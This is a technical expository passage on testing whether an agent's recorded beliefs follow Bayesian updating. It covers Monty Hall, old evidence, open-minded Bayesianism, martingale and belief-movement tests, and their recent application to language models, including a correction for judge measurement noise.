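$$P(\text{door 1} \mid \text{host opens 3}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\,q}{\tfrac{1}{3}\,q + \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

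If the host chooses at random, $q$ is ½ and the answer is ⅓, so switching doubles your chance of winning. When he opens door 3, the simple calculation is right only if $q$ is 1, which means that he always opens door 3 when he can. But such a host opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, and the simple calculation is then badly wrong, so no habit of the host's makes it right for both doors.

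Grünwald and Halpern explain the puzzle with a condition from statistics called coarsening at random. Suppose the agent learns that the true state of the world is somewhere in a set $U$. It may conditionalize on $U$ alone if the probability of being told $U$ is the same in every state that belongs to $U$:

$$P(\text{told } U \mid w) = P(\text{told } U \mid w') \quad \text{for all } w, w' \text{ in } U \text{ with positive probability}$$

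The Monty Hall problem violates the condition because the host is certain to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 but may not if it is behind door 1. The condition is guaranteed to hold only when the sets of possibilities the agent could be told do not overlap. The coin agent meets this requirement as long as it sees every flip, because no flip is both heads and tails. In Monty Hall, "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" overlap because both are true when the car is behind door 1.

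Overlap also undermines the betting argument. A contestant who uses the simple calculation values a ticket on door 1 at ⅓ before the host opens a door and at ½ afterwards, whichever door he opens. A bookmaker can buy the ticket from the contestant for ⅓ and sell it back for ½, for a guaranteed profit of ⅙. So an agent who conditionalizes on a true proposition can still be open to a Dutch book. The philosopher Gallow sees a conflict between the premise that it is irrational to be open to a sure loss and the view that rational revision depends only on prior beliefs and evidence. He concludes that Dutch books over time give no valid argument for conditionalization.

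The usual remedy is to conditionalize on "the host opened door 3", which takes account of the host's habits and excludes "the host opened door 2". Grünwald and Halpern point out that this is often hard. The agent needs probabilities for everything it might have been told in every possible situation. Judy Benjamin, for example, could hardly have listed the possible radio messages before she heard one.

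Statisticians meet the same problem with missing data. In a drug trial, some patients drop out before their final measurement, and the analysis is much simpler if the drug's effect on them was the same as on everyone else. This assumption is coarsening at random for a measurement that is either known exactly or not at all. If the patients who drop out are mostly those the drug failed to help, the assumption makes the drug look better than it is. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that no one can refute the assumption from the incomplete data alone, because for any pattern of observations, some distribution satisfies the assumption and fits equally well.

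The contestant's log similarly doesn't show why the beliefs changed. A step from ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ to ½, ½, 0 is a correct Bayesian update for someone who believes the host opens door 3 whenever he can, but someone who never thought about the host could record the same step. An observer could tell them apart by asking each, before the game, what they would believe if the host opened door 2.

### Old evidence and logical consequences

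The probability axioms require an agent to be certain of every logical truth, including those that would take a century to work out. Calculations often surprise scientists, which could not happen if they met this standard.

Clark Glymour (1980) made this into a well-known objection in *Theory and Evidence*. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists regarded this as strong support for the theory. But if a Bayesian agent already knows the astronomical fact $E$, then $P(E) = 1$ and $P(E \mid h) = 1$, so

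$$P(h \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(E)} = P(h)$$

The old evidence cannot raise the probability of the new theory at all.

Daniel Garber suggested that physicists became more confident in general relativity in 1915 because they had just learned that it implies the known figure for Mercury's orbit. Suppose a physicist gives the theory odds of 1:9 and thinks the calculation is ten times as likely to give 43 arcseconds if the theory is true as if it is false. When it does, the odds become 10:9. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, except that the agent has to be uncertain about a matter of logic or mathematics. The probability axioms do not allow that, so Garber relaxed them. His proposal explains only why confidence rose when physicists learned the result, not why we still regard Mercury's orbit as evidence for relativity now that nobody learns anything new from the calculation.

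The physicist's belief log would show the probability of general relativity rising from 0.1 to 0.53 at a step with no new observation. An observer who applied the formula from the previous section would get a likelihood ratio of 10 and might search the telescope records for the cause of the rise. If an agent spends time thinking, the log needs to include completed calculations as well as observations.

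### New hypotheses

Einstein also had to think of general relativity before anyone could give it a probability. A standard Bayesian agent can't add a new hypothesis in this way, because any hypothesis outside its space has probability zero, and updating keeps it at zero.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, propose open-minded Bayesianism, which has roots in the work of Abner Shimony and Hilary Putnam. Alongside its explicit hypotheses, the agent keeps a "catch-all" that stands for all the hypotheses nobody has thought of yet. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood are symbols without numerical values. In the "silent" version, the agent ignores the catch-all, treats all its probabilities as conditional on the current list of hypotheses, and gives a new hypothesis any posterior it chooses. In the "hybrid" version, the agent takes a new hypothesis's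 prior from the probability reserved for the catch-all, then calculates its posterior from all the data so far.

In all three versions, the odds between the old hypotheses stay the same, as D'Agostini noted of enlarged hypothesis spaces. Suppose the coin agent, after two heads and a tail, adds a fourth hypothesis with probability 0.2. The probabilities of the other three fall from 0.112, 0.439 and 0.449 to 0.090, 0.351 and 0.359. An observer who compared only those three would find likelihood ratios of exactly 1, as if the agent had seen nothing relevant, even though its forecasts may have changed a good deal. The observer couldn't calculate a likelihood ratio for the fourth hypothesis, because it has no earlier odds.

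Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, ask whether such an agent still learns the truth in the long run. The forecasts of a standard Bayesian agent are guaranteed to approach the true ones with probability one if the agent gives the true hypothesis positive probability from the start. Sterkenburg and de Heide find that all the proposed open-minded versions lose this guarantee, even once someone has formulated the true hypothesis and the agent has adopted it.

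The silent version fails in simple cases. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.9, and false hypotheses keep turning up that predict tails on the next flip with certainty. If the agent gives each of them a posterior slightly above 0.1, its forecast for tails can never settle at the true chance of 0.1.

The reserve in the hybrid version limits the total prior that new hypotheses can receive, but a small prior is little protection against a hypothesis tailored to the data. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives the true hypothesis a prior of ½ and keeps ½ in reserve. After four flips, somebody proposes a hypothesis that gave those four results a probability of 1 and gives heads a probability of 0.8 on the next flip. It receives a prior of ¼. The fair-coin hypothesis gave the four results a probability of 1/16, so the odds are 8:1 in favour of the new hypothesis, and the agent's forecast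 for heads jumps to about 0.77. The new hypothesis soon loses probability, but another can arrive after five more flips with a prior of ⅛ and have the same effect. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that with slightly longer waits each time this can go on for ever, whatever the coin does, and the forecasts never converge.

The guarantee applies to an agent whose hypotheses were all present when it made its forecasts. It doesn't cover this case, even though the true hypothesis never loses its share of the prior, because each overfitted hypothesis is added later and gets full credit for flips that had already happened.

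Their repair removes that credit by giving each new hypothesis the same likelihood on the past data as the agent's own forecasts. In the example, the new hypothesis gets a likelihood of 1/16 for the first four flips, the same as the fair coin. Its probability on arrival is therefore its share of the prior, ⅓, and the forecast moves only to 0.6. Later hypotheses get their priors from a shrinking reserve, so they have less and less effect. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, once the true hypothesis is on the list, this agent's forecasts for the next observation approach the true ones with probability one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the result extends to forecasts about the whole future. If only finitely many new hypotheses arrive, the original versions converge too.

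The repair creates a problem that Glymour would recognise. An agent that follows it can give general relativity no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because the anomaly was known before the theory. Some philosophers would accept this, because they think a theory devised with knowledge of the data should not be rewarded for fitting them. But Einstein did not adjust a free parameter to get 43 arcseconds per century, and the rule treats his theory like a curve drawn through the points. In the agent's log, the row where a new hypothesis enters is the one to examine most closely. It should record the date, the prior, and the likelihood the agent assigned for the data it already had.

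### Evidence read in the light of belief

So far the agent's evidence has been separate from its opinions, even when it was uncertain or incomplete. Suppose instead that the coin agent sees one head but cannot see the next five flips. Its predictive probability of heads is above a half, so it reasons that each flip probably landed heads and records five more heads. The odds of 0.8 against 0.2 rise from 4:1 to 4,096:1, although the agent has observed only one flip. An unseen flip is equally probable under every hypothesis, so the odds should have stayed at 4:1.

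Even the fullest record described in the previous section would not reveal this mistake. The logged observations, likelihoods and posteriors would all be consistent with one another, because the error is in what the agent entered as an observation. To find it, an observer needs the raw input from before the agent interpreted it.

This kind of circularity is hard to avoid when learning from other people's words. Readers judge how trustworthy a source is partly by whether it agrees with what they already believe, and they get many of those beliefs from the sources they trust. *When Learning Becomes Impossible* (Asher and Hunter, 2022) analyses such readers with a Bayesian model and finds that they can reach interpretive blindness, a state in which no further testimony can correct them. This result follows from Bayesian inference itself and fairly mild assumptions about how belief affects the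 interpretation of evidence. The risk is greatest when a body of testimony has a reply to every possible objection, for instance that all its critics are lying. In the model, adding higher-level constraints that favour good habits of reasoning does not always help.

A belief log of one of these readers might show a series of reasonable-looking updates towards certainty. But the likelihood ratios would measure how much the reader trusted each source at the time, so an outsider who treated them as independent evidence would count the reader's original opinion repeatedly.

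### Computing with Bayes' rule and behaving as if

An agent might satisfy every condition above without using Bayes' rule. For example, a device could count heads and tails and look up its forecasts in a printed table. After two heads and a tail, it would find the entry for 2 and 1 and output 0.601 as the probability of heads. Its forecasts would match the coin agent's exactly, even though it contains no hypotheses and no posterior.

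We could still write out a belief log for the device, with the same three columns, but we would be supplying the hypotheses ourselves. Other sets of possible biases, with other weights, would lead to the same forecasts over any fixed number of flips. In the original coin agent, someone could change the stored value of 0.449 from the last row to 0.1 and the next forecast would change, but the device contains nothing that corresponds to that value.

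Large agents probably fall somewhere between these cases, since few could store a list of every possible state of the world and revise each entry after each observation. An agent can instead keep many small, connected models and update only the parts that an observation affects. If it sees rain, it should revise its beliefs about the pavement, but it doesn't need to reconsider the price of copper. If it does this correctly, it ends up with the same beliefs as an agent that recalculated everything.

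To save time, the agent may also store the results of past calculations, which can go out of date. It might learn that a bridge has closed while its stored estimate of the journey to work still assumes the bridge is open. A log taken at that moment would contain two contradictory beliefs. A later row would show the estimate changing when the agent recalculated it, even though the agent had observed nothing new, as with the physicist's leap in 1915.

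Bayesian models of the human mind often predict people's judgments well, but psychologists have long disagreed about how to interpret them. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, criticise researchers who try to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, and compare this approach to behaviourism, which also tried to do without mental processes. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that a modeller can fit almost any behaviour by choosing the priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the results, and that researchers seldom compare their Bayesian models with alternatives that might do as well.

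In their reply, *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) argue that most Bayesian models describe the problem the mind has to solve and what a good solution looks like, and leave open which mental processes reach it. They say that few Bayesian modellers believe people are optimal or that the brain literally applies Bayes' rule.

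The reply is a reasonable defence of the research, but it leaves open the most important question for a belief log, which is whether the agent held the recorded beliefs. A psychologist who fits a Bayesian model to a volunteer's choices can print out a posterior for every trial. If the model describes only the problem and its ideal solution, the volunteer may never have held any of those posteriors, even though they may predict her next choice very well. To learn how she arrived at that choice, the psychologist would need evidence about her mental processes, such as how long she took, which mistakes she made and what she could remember afterwards.

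## Testing from recorded beliefs whether an agent is Bayesian

An observer who has an agent's likelihoods can recompute each update and check it, but many observers have only the agent's beliefs. For example, a psychologist may know how probable a volunteer considers each of several explanations, but not what the volunteer has read since the last interview or how well each explanation predicted it. The psychologist can still ask whether any Bayesian agent could have given the same answers.

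A single log of beliefs is consistent with Bayesian updating unless a probability rises from zero. If every hypothesis has a positive probability in two successive rows, we can divide each new probability by the old one and scale the results down together until none exceeds one. With these numbers as likelihoods, Bayes' rule turns the first row into the second exactly. So even if the coin agent's rows are shuffled, another Bayesian agent could have produced the same log from different observations.

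### Any pattern of beliefs fits some model

A single log contains only one posterior for each step. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, considers an observer with far more data. In a large population, all agents start with the same prior, and each receives one private observation from the same source. Agents who receive the same observation respond in the same way. The observer sees every agent's beliefs before and after the observation, without error, and so knows the whole distribution of posteriors.

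The observer then looks for a subjective model, meaning a joint distribution over hypotheses and observations that the agents might have had in mind. The model must match the recorded prior and give positive probability to every observation that occurs. Applying Bayes' rule to the model must produce the recorded posteriors. Molavi proves that with finitely many hypotheses, such a model exists if and only if the average posterior gives zero probability to every hypothesis whose prior was zero. If every hypothesis starts with a positive probability, such a model exists for any distribution of posteriors.

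Every agent can start at 50% for some hypothesis and end at 90% even if they all use Bayes' rule correctly. They would be irrational if they had known they were about to become confident, since they should then have been confident already. But they may have expected to rise to 90% half the time and fall to 10% the other half. For instance, they might have thought that a certain observation had a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis was true and 0.1 if it was false. Its overall probability would then be 0.5, and Bayes' rule gives 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9 for anyone who makes it. If the alternative observation never occurs, every agent ends at 90% because they were all wrong about how likely each observation was.

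Molavi's proof uses the same trick in general. Let $b_0$ be the prior and $\bar b_1$ the average posterior, and choose a number $c$ greater than 1 such that $\bar b_1(h) \le c\,b_0(h)$ for every hypothesis $h$. Suppose the agents gave a total probability of $1/c$ to the observations that really occur, in the right proportions, and the rest to an observation that never occurs. After that phantom observation they would have held

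$$b_{\text{phantom}}(h) = \frac{c\,b_0(h) - \bar b_1(h)}{c-1}.$$

The choice of $c$ ensures that none of these probabilities is negative. Averaging over what the agents expected gives back the prior:

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\bar b_1(h) + \frac{c-1}{c}\,b_{\text{phantom}}(h) = b_0(h)$$

In the example, setting $c$ to 2 gives the fall to 10%. Setting it to 1.8 gives agents who expected their belief to rise to 90% with probability 5/9, and otherwise expected to rule the hypothesis out. More than one model therefore fits even this simple pattern.

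With infinitely many hypotheses, the same value of $c$ has to work for every set of them. Suppose the agents' prior is uniform over coin biases from 0 to 1, and every agent becomes certain that the bias is exactly 0.5. No value of $c$ works, because the prior probability of that bias was zero.

The theorem also covers populations whose posteriors differ. In Molavi's example, everyone starts at 50%, a quarter of the agents rise to 80%, and the rest become certain. One model that fits these beliefs assigns probability 0.3125 to the observation that leads to 80%, 0.25 to the one that leads to certainty, and 0.4375 to a phantom observation that would have refuted the hypothesis. As Molavi points out, almost any non-Bayesian way of updating therefore produces the same beliefs as Bayes' rule with a wrong model of the evidence.

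### Two stricter conditions

Economists often use much stronger tests, and Molavi attributes the difference to the tests' assumptions about the agents' model. The best known test is Bayes plausibility, which requires the average posterior to equal the prior. The population that always moves from 50% to 90% fails this test because its average posterior is 90%. Aumann and Maschler (1995) and, later, Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that Bayes plausibility is the only restriction on a Bayesian agent's posteriors, but their result holds only if the agent knows the true probability of each observation.

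Shmaya and Yariv (2016) let the agent be wrong about how probable the observations are, but not about which ones are possible. This rules out phantom observations, which the agent thinks possible but which cannot occur. With two hypotheses, their condition requires the prior to lie strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless beliefs do not move at all. With more hypotheses, the prior must be a weighted average of the possible posteriors, with every weight positive. Assuming that the agent knows which observations are possible is reasonable in a laboratory, where the experimenter can tell people exactly what they might see, but harder to defend for someone following the news.

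The table applies the three conditions to populations that all start at 50%.

| What happens to the agents' beliefs | Any subjective model allowed (Molavi) | Agents know which observations are possible (Shmaya and Yariv) | Agents know the probability of each observation (Bayes plausibility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rise to 90% | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Three quarters rise to 90%, one quarter fall to 10% | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |
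| Half rise to 90%, half fall to 10% | consistent | consistent | consistent |

The agents in the second row could be Bayesians who expected good and bad news equally often but happened to live in a world with three times as much good news as bad.

### Asking agents what they expect to believe

An observer can ask the agents what they expected instead of assuming it. In *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser (2023) separate an agent's way of forming beliefs into an updating rule, which determines the posterior after each observation, and a forecast, which is a probability distribution over the posteriors the agent might hold after the next observation.

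Recording an agent's forecast of its own future belief makes the test much stricter. A Bayesian agent's forecast must average to its present belief, whatever its model. For an agent at 50%, a forecast of reaching 90% or 10% with equal probability is coherent. If the agent instead forecasts that it will certainly reach 90%, no model can make it Bayesian, because its forecast averages 90%.

Bohren and Hauser add a condition like Shmaya and Yariv's, that the agent's forecast includes exactly the posteriors that its updating rule can produce. They prove that any rule and forecast that meet both conditions correspond to one subjective model and no other, apart from differences that affect neither the posteriors nor the forecast. If the forecast gives probability $f(q)$ to a posterior $q$, then under hypothesis $h$ the observation that leads there has probability

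$$P(q \mid h) = f(q)\,\frac{q(h)}{b_0(h)}.$$

This is the formula that recovered likelihoods from a recorded marginal likelihood, with $f(q)$ as the marginal likelihood. Unlike that record, a forecast also includes observations the agent might have made but did not. Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of all possible observations must add up to one, and they do exactly when the forecast averages to the prior.

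Suppose an agent starts at 50% and can end at 20%, 50% or 80%. The posteriors show that the observation leading to 80% is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the agent's forecast gives the three outcomes probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, that observation has probability 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the forecast gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, these probabilities are 0.64 and 0.16. An agent with the second forecast expects its evidence to be informative more often, but a record of posteriors alone would not reveal this.

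A person's forecast and updating rule can be wrong in different ways. Bohren and Hauser describe a firm that inspects new technologies one at a time and decides when to stop searching. If the firm interprets its tests correctly but forecasts that they will be more precise than they are, it searches too long because it overvalues the information still to come. If it reads too much into each result and searching is cheap, it stops too soon because it trusts the first good result.

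Another line of research varies whether the evidence arrives all at once or in parts. Cripps (2018), in *Divisible Updating*, studies rules under which an agent reaches the same final belief either way. Bayes' rule has this property, but so do other rules. Suppose an agent is deciding whether a coin's chance of heads is 0.8 or 0.2, and squares every likelihood ratio before using it. One head multiplies the odds by 16 instead of 4, and two heads multiply them by 256, whether the agent sees the flips separately or together. An agent that partly forgets what it knew, by taking the square root of its old odds before each update, lacks this property. Starting from even odds, it goes to 4:1 and then 8:1 if it sees the two heads separately, but to 16:1 if it sees them together.

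An experimenter can check for divisibility without knowing the agent's likelihoods by giving one copy of the agent all the evidence at once, giving another copy the same evidence in parts, and comparing their final beliefs. The squaring agent would pass, so the check cannot establish that an agent is Bayesian. Cripps shows that divisible rules amount to Bayes' rule applied to transformed beliefs, and that a divisible rule is Bayes' rule itself if the beliefs also form a martingale.

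### The martingale property

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. A Bayesian agent's probability for a hypothesis is a martingale if the agent's own predictions supply the expectation. To prove this, average the possible posteriors over the possible observations:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,P(h \mid x) = \sum_x P(x \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all observations add up to one under $h$.

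The original coin agent at first considers heads and tails equally probable. Its posterior for the 0.8 hypothesis would be 0.533 after heads and 0.133 after tails, which average to its prior of 0.333. After one head, it expects another with probability 0.62. Its posterior would then be 0.688 after heads and 0.281 after tails, and 0.62 × 0.688 + 0.38 × 0.281 = 0.533, its current probability for the hypothesis.

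The real coin may not behave as the agent predicts. If its chance of heads really is 0.8, the agent's average posterior after one flip is 0.8 × 0.533 + 0.2 × 0.133 = 0.453. Across a thousand such agents, each with a coin of this kind, the average belief would rise from 0.333 to about 0.453, even though every agent is Bayesian. If a third of the coins were of each type, the agents' prior would be correct and the average would stay at 0.333.

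### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test that needs only the recorded probabilities. The test relies on the idea that a rational agent that keeps changing its mind should, on average, become more certain.

Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's probability at time $t$ that some event will happen. Its movement over one step is $(\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t)^2$. Its uncertainty is $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. Subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the movement and simplify:

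$$(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2 - \big[\pi_t(1-\pi_t) - \pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\big] = (2\pi_t - 1)(\pi_t - \pi_{t+1})$$

At time $t$ the agent already knows $2\pi_t - 1$, and if its beliefs are a martingale, the expected value of $\pi_t - \pi_{t+1}$ is zero, so the expected value of their product is also zero. Summed over any period, total movement and total reduction in uncertainty are therefore equal on average. If the agent always ends up certain, its expected total movement equals its initial uncertainty, $\pi_0(1-\pi_0)$.

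In Augenblick and Rabin's example, someone watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and estimates the probability that both are heads. The initial probability is ¼, so the initial uncertainty is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16.

| Flips | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | ¼, ½, 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| heads, tails | ¼, ½, 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| tails, heads | ¼, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
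| tails, tails | ¼, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally probable, so the expected movement is a quarter of 12/16, or 3/16. Any other way of learning the answer from the same starting point, whether quickly or through many small hints, would have the same expected movement.

For a log with many hypotheses, the observer totals the movement across all of them and does the same for the uncertainty. The coin agent's first flip changes two of its three probabilities by 0.2 each, so the total movement is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Its total uncertainty also falls by 0.08, from 0.667 to 0.587.

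A single log can occasionally raise suspicion that an agent is not Bayesian. For a Bayesian agent that starts at 50%, the expected movement is ¼, and since movement is never negative, it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove a lower threshold of about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true threshold is nearer 1.31. An agent that starts at 50% and then swings between 20% and 80% passes 2.07 after six swings, although no single swing is remarkable.

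Very little movement in a single log is not enough to tell whether an agent is Bayesian. For example, a politician might be sure to win unless he blunders before election day, with an even chance of avoiding a blunder. Each day without one slightly raises a Bayesian agent's probability that he will win. If he never blunders, that probability rises from 50% to 100% in hundreds of tiny steps whose squares add up to almost nothing. Even a perfect Bayesian would produce such a log half the time. With many logs, a tester can average the difference between movement and reduction over all the steps and apply an ordinary statistical test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only if the total movement in the data is at least 3, because with less the test may reject Bayesian agents too often.

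Some agents that are not Bayesian pass this test. When the current belief is 50%, the factor $2\pi_t - 1$ is zero, so the two sides are equal whatever the agent does next. The population that always moves from 50% to 90% therefore passes, with a movement of 0.16 and a reduction in uncertainty of 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, although comparing its average belief before and after would reveal the drift. An agent that stays at 90% and ignores all evidence also passes, because both quantities are zero. Adding the actual outcome as a final row can reveal this failure. If the events the agent rates at 90% happen only half the time, the average movement is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, but the reduction in uncertainty is only 0.09.

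The test also needs probabilities, and many records contain only expected values. An economist whose expected inflation rate jumps repeatedly between 0.01 and 0.99 could still be Bayesian. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can have a probability arbitrarily close to 1 for some Bayesian agent. If the quantity could turn out to be ten billion or minus ten billion, a small chance of either extreme can balance each jump. Such extremes are impossible for probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. To test expected values, the observer also needs the agent's variance, because its expected fall equals the expected movement for a Bayesian.

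### What a failed test rejects

Molavi's theorem shows that nearly every set of beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule. Many still fail Augenblick and Rabin's test because it also assumes that the agent's prior matches the true chance of the event and that the agent knows how its evidence arises. A failed test is therefore evidence that the agent violates Bayes' rule or has an incorrect model, but it can't distinguish between the two.

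The agent that squares its likelihood ratios shows why. Suppose it knows that half of all coins have a 0.8 chance of heads and half have a 0.2 chance. After one head, its odds that the coin favors heads are 16:1, a probability of 0.941, when the correct probability is 0.8. The next flip lands heads with probability 0.68. The agent's probability then rises to 0.996 after heads or returns to 0.5 after tails, for an average of 0.837. On this step its movement averages 0.064 while its uncertainty increases by an average of 0.027, so the test would reject it over enough coins.

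A Bayesian agent that mistakenly believes the two types of coin have heads probabilities of 0.941 and 0.059 fails the same test by the same margin, although it always follows Bayes' rule. Its likelihood ratio for heads is 16, so its probabilities match those of the squaring agent after every sequence of flips. Under its own predictions, however, its beliefs are a martingale. After one head, it predicts another with probability 0.889, so its expected next belief is 0.889 × 0.996 + 0.111 × 0.5 = 0.941, which equals its current belief.

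A recorded forecast would distinguish the two explanations. The Bayesian agent forecasts an 88.9% chance that its belief will reach 0.996. If the squaring agent gives the correct chance of 68%, its expected next belief is 0.837 while its current belief is 0.941, and no model can reconcile those numbers. To test whether an agent is Bayesian, one should therefore record what it expects to believe next. Which explanation is right may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to rely on the agent.

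### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to three data sets. The first contained the beliefs of over 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who revised their beliefs too much about one event tended to do so about others, which suggests a lasting trait.

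According to Augenblick and Rabin's analysis, overreacting to new evidence and neglecting earlier evidence make beliefs move too much, while underreaction and strong confirmation bias make them move too little. The 20% figure therefore narrows down the possible explanations, but it does not show whether the forecasters misapplied Bayes' rule or applied it to a mistaken idea of how informative the news was.

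The second set came from an algorithm on the website Fangraphs that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning as the game goes on. For games from 2006 to 2010, its probabilities showed slightly too much reduction in uncertainty for the amount of movement. A program has no emotions or faulty memory, so this result shows that small errors in a model can be enough to fail the test.

The third set contained prices for individual sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange. Augenblick and Rabin treated each price as the market's probability and removed rapid changes that looked like noise from individual trades. Movement and reduction in uncertainty were then nearly equal. The prices combine many people's bets, so the result does not imply that any individual bettor is Bayesian.

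### Tests on language models

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured whether a model's starting belief predicts how its belief will change as it reasons. They regressed the change in belief on the starting belief:

$$\Delta b = M\,b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \text{error}$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero if beliefs are a martingale. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, assigned a probability to the belief expressed in each model's reasoning.

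When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had a positive score. The three exceptions came from paper reviews with instructions to stick to the initial view, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a score of 0.103, the expected change in belief is about 8 percentage points higher for a model that starts at 90% than for one that starts at 10%.

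He et al. cite Molavi for the view that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality. Molavi's 2024 revision shows that this is true only of agents with correct beliefs about their evidence. A positive score could also arise if models' first answers are too cautious. Suppose that events they initially put at 70% happen 80% of the time, and events they put at 30% happen 20%. Good reasoning would then move probabilities away from the middle and produce a positive slope without any stubbornness.

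He et al. have some evidence against this innocent explanation. On the forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate final predictions. They did not find this relationship for paper reviews, where they suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy to judge accuracy by. The score can also miss violations, since a model that raised every probability by 0.1 would have a slope of zero.

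Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided the need for a correct model of the world. They had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer each multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all their previous answers in view. They computed the model's exact probability for each option before every answer. Because the model generated the answers itself, its predictions were the true probabilities of what it would see next. A failure on this test therefore can't be due to a mistaken view of how the evidence arises.

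The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized, so the models violated the martingale property at first. The drift was smaller if the researchers first showed the model a few answers it had given independently, or if they trained it to match its own later predictions. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and a stable average does not guarantee even the martingale property.

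A Bayesian agent can also fail this test. The recorded probabilities are for the next answer, not for a fixed hypothesis, and they need not form a martingale if the agent expects the answers to follow a pattern. For example, a reader who has seen many lists might reasonably expect the first item to differ from the fifth. The early drift is evidence against a Bayesian agent that treats its answers like flips of one coin, but a Bayesian agent with other hypotheses could show the same drift.

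### How measurement noise imitates overreaction

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite of entrenchment. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments across seven datasets in protein design, chemistry and materials science, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge model read the reasoning and estimated the probability the tested model gave to each option, such as a particular solvent, being in the best combination. The belief tests left out the metal catalyst dataset because its options were too hard to separate.

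In the remaining six, all the models overreacted to new data, even when the researchers replaced the chemical names with meaningless labels. Their beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones. A second estimate of their beliefs, based on the experiments they chose, agreed well with the judge's.

Before drawing this conclusion, Akke and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that errors in the judge's readings only looked like changes in the model's belief. Suppose a model's real belief is 0.6 in every round, so it has learned nothing, and each of the judge's readings is randomly either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Two successive readings are the same half the time and differ by 0.2 the other half. The average squared change in the readings is therefore 0.02, even though the real change is zero.

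The apparent uncertainty does not fall to match this movement. A reading of 0.7 gives an uncertainty of 0.21 and a reading of 0.5 gives 0.25, for an average of 0.23. This is 0.01 below the true value of 0.24 in every round, so the average reduction is zero. The test therefore finds 0.02 of excess movement per step, even though the agent has made no mistake.

Noise distorts the Martingale Score in the same direction. A reading of 0.7 can only stay the same or fall, and a reading of 0.5 can only stay the same or rise, so high readings appear to predict falls. In general, write each recorded belief as $b_t = \beta_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the real belief and $\varepsilon_t$ is an independent error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The recorded change is

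$$b_{t+1} - b_t = (\beta_{t+1} - \beta_t) + \varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t.$$

The two errors add $2\sigma^2$ to the average movement. The error $\varepsilon_t$ also appears in the starting belief with a plus sign and in the change with a minus sign, so the slope for a rational agent is not zero but

$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\beta_t) + \sigma^2}.$$

If real beliefs vary across questions with a variance of 0.04 and the errors have a variance of 0.01, the slope is −0.2, and an observer would conclude that this rational agent seriously overreacts.

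Akke and colleagues correct the slope using the recorded belief from one round earlier, $b_{t-1}$. Its error, $\varepsilon_{t-1}$, does not appear in the change from $t$ to $t+1$, so dividing the covariance of the change with $b_{t-1}$ by the covariance of $b_t$ with $b_{t-1}$ removes the bias. They correct the movement using the fact that two successive recorded changes share one error with opposite signs. If the real changes are uncorrelated, as they are for a rational agent, the product of the two recorded changes averages $-\sigma^2$. Multiplying this average by −2 gives the amount to subtract.

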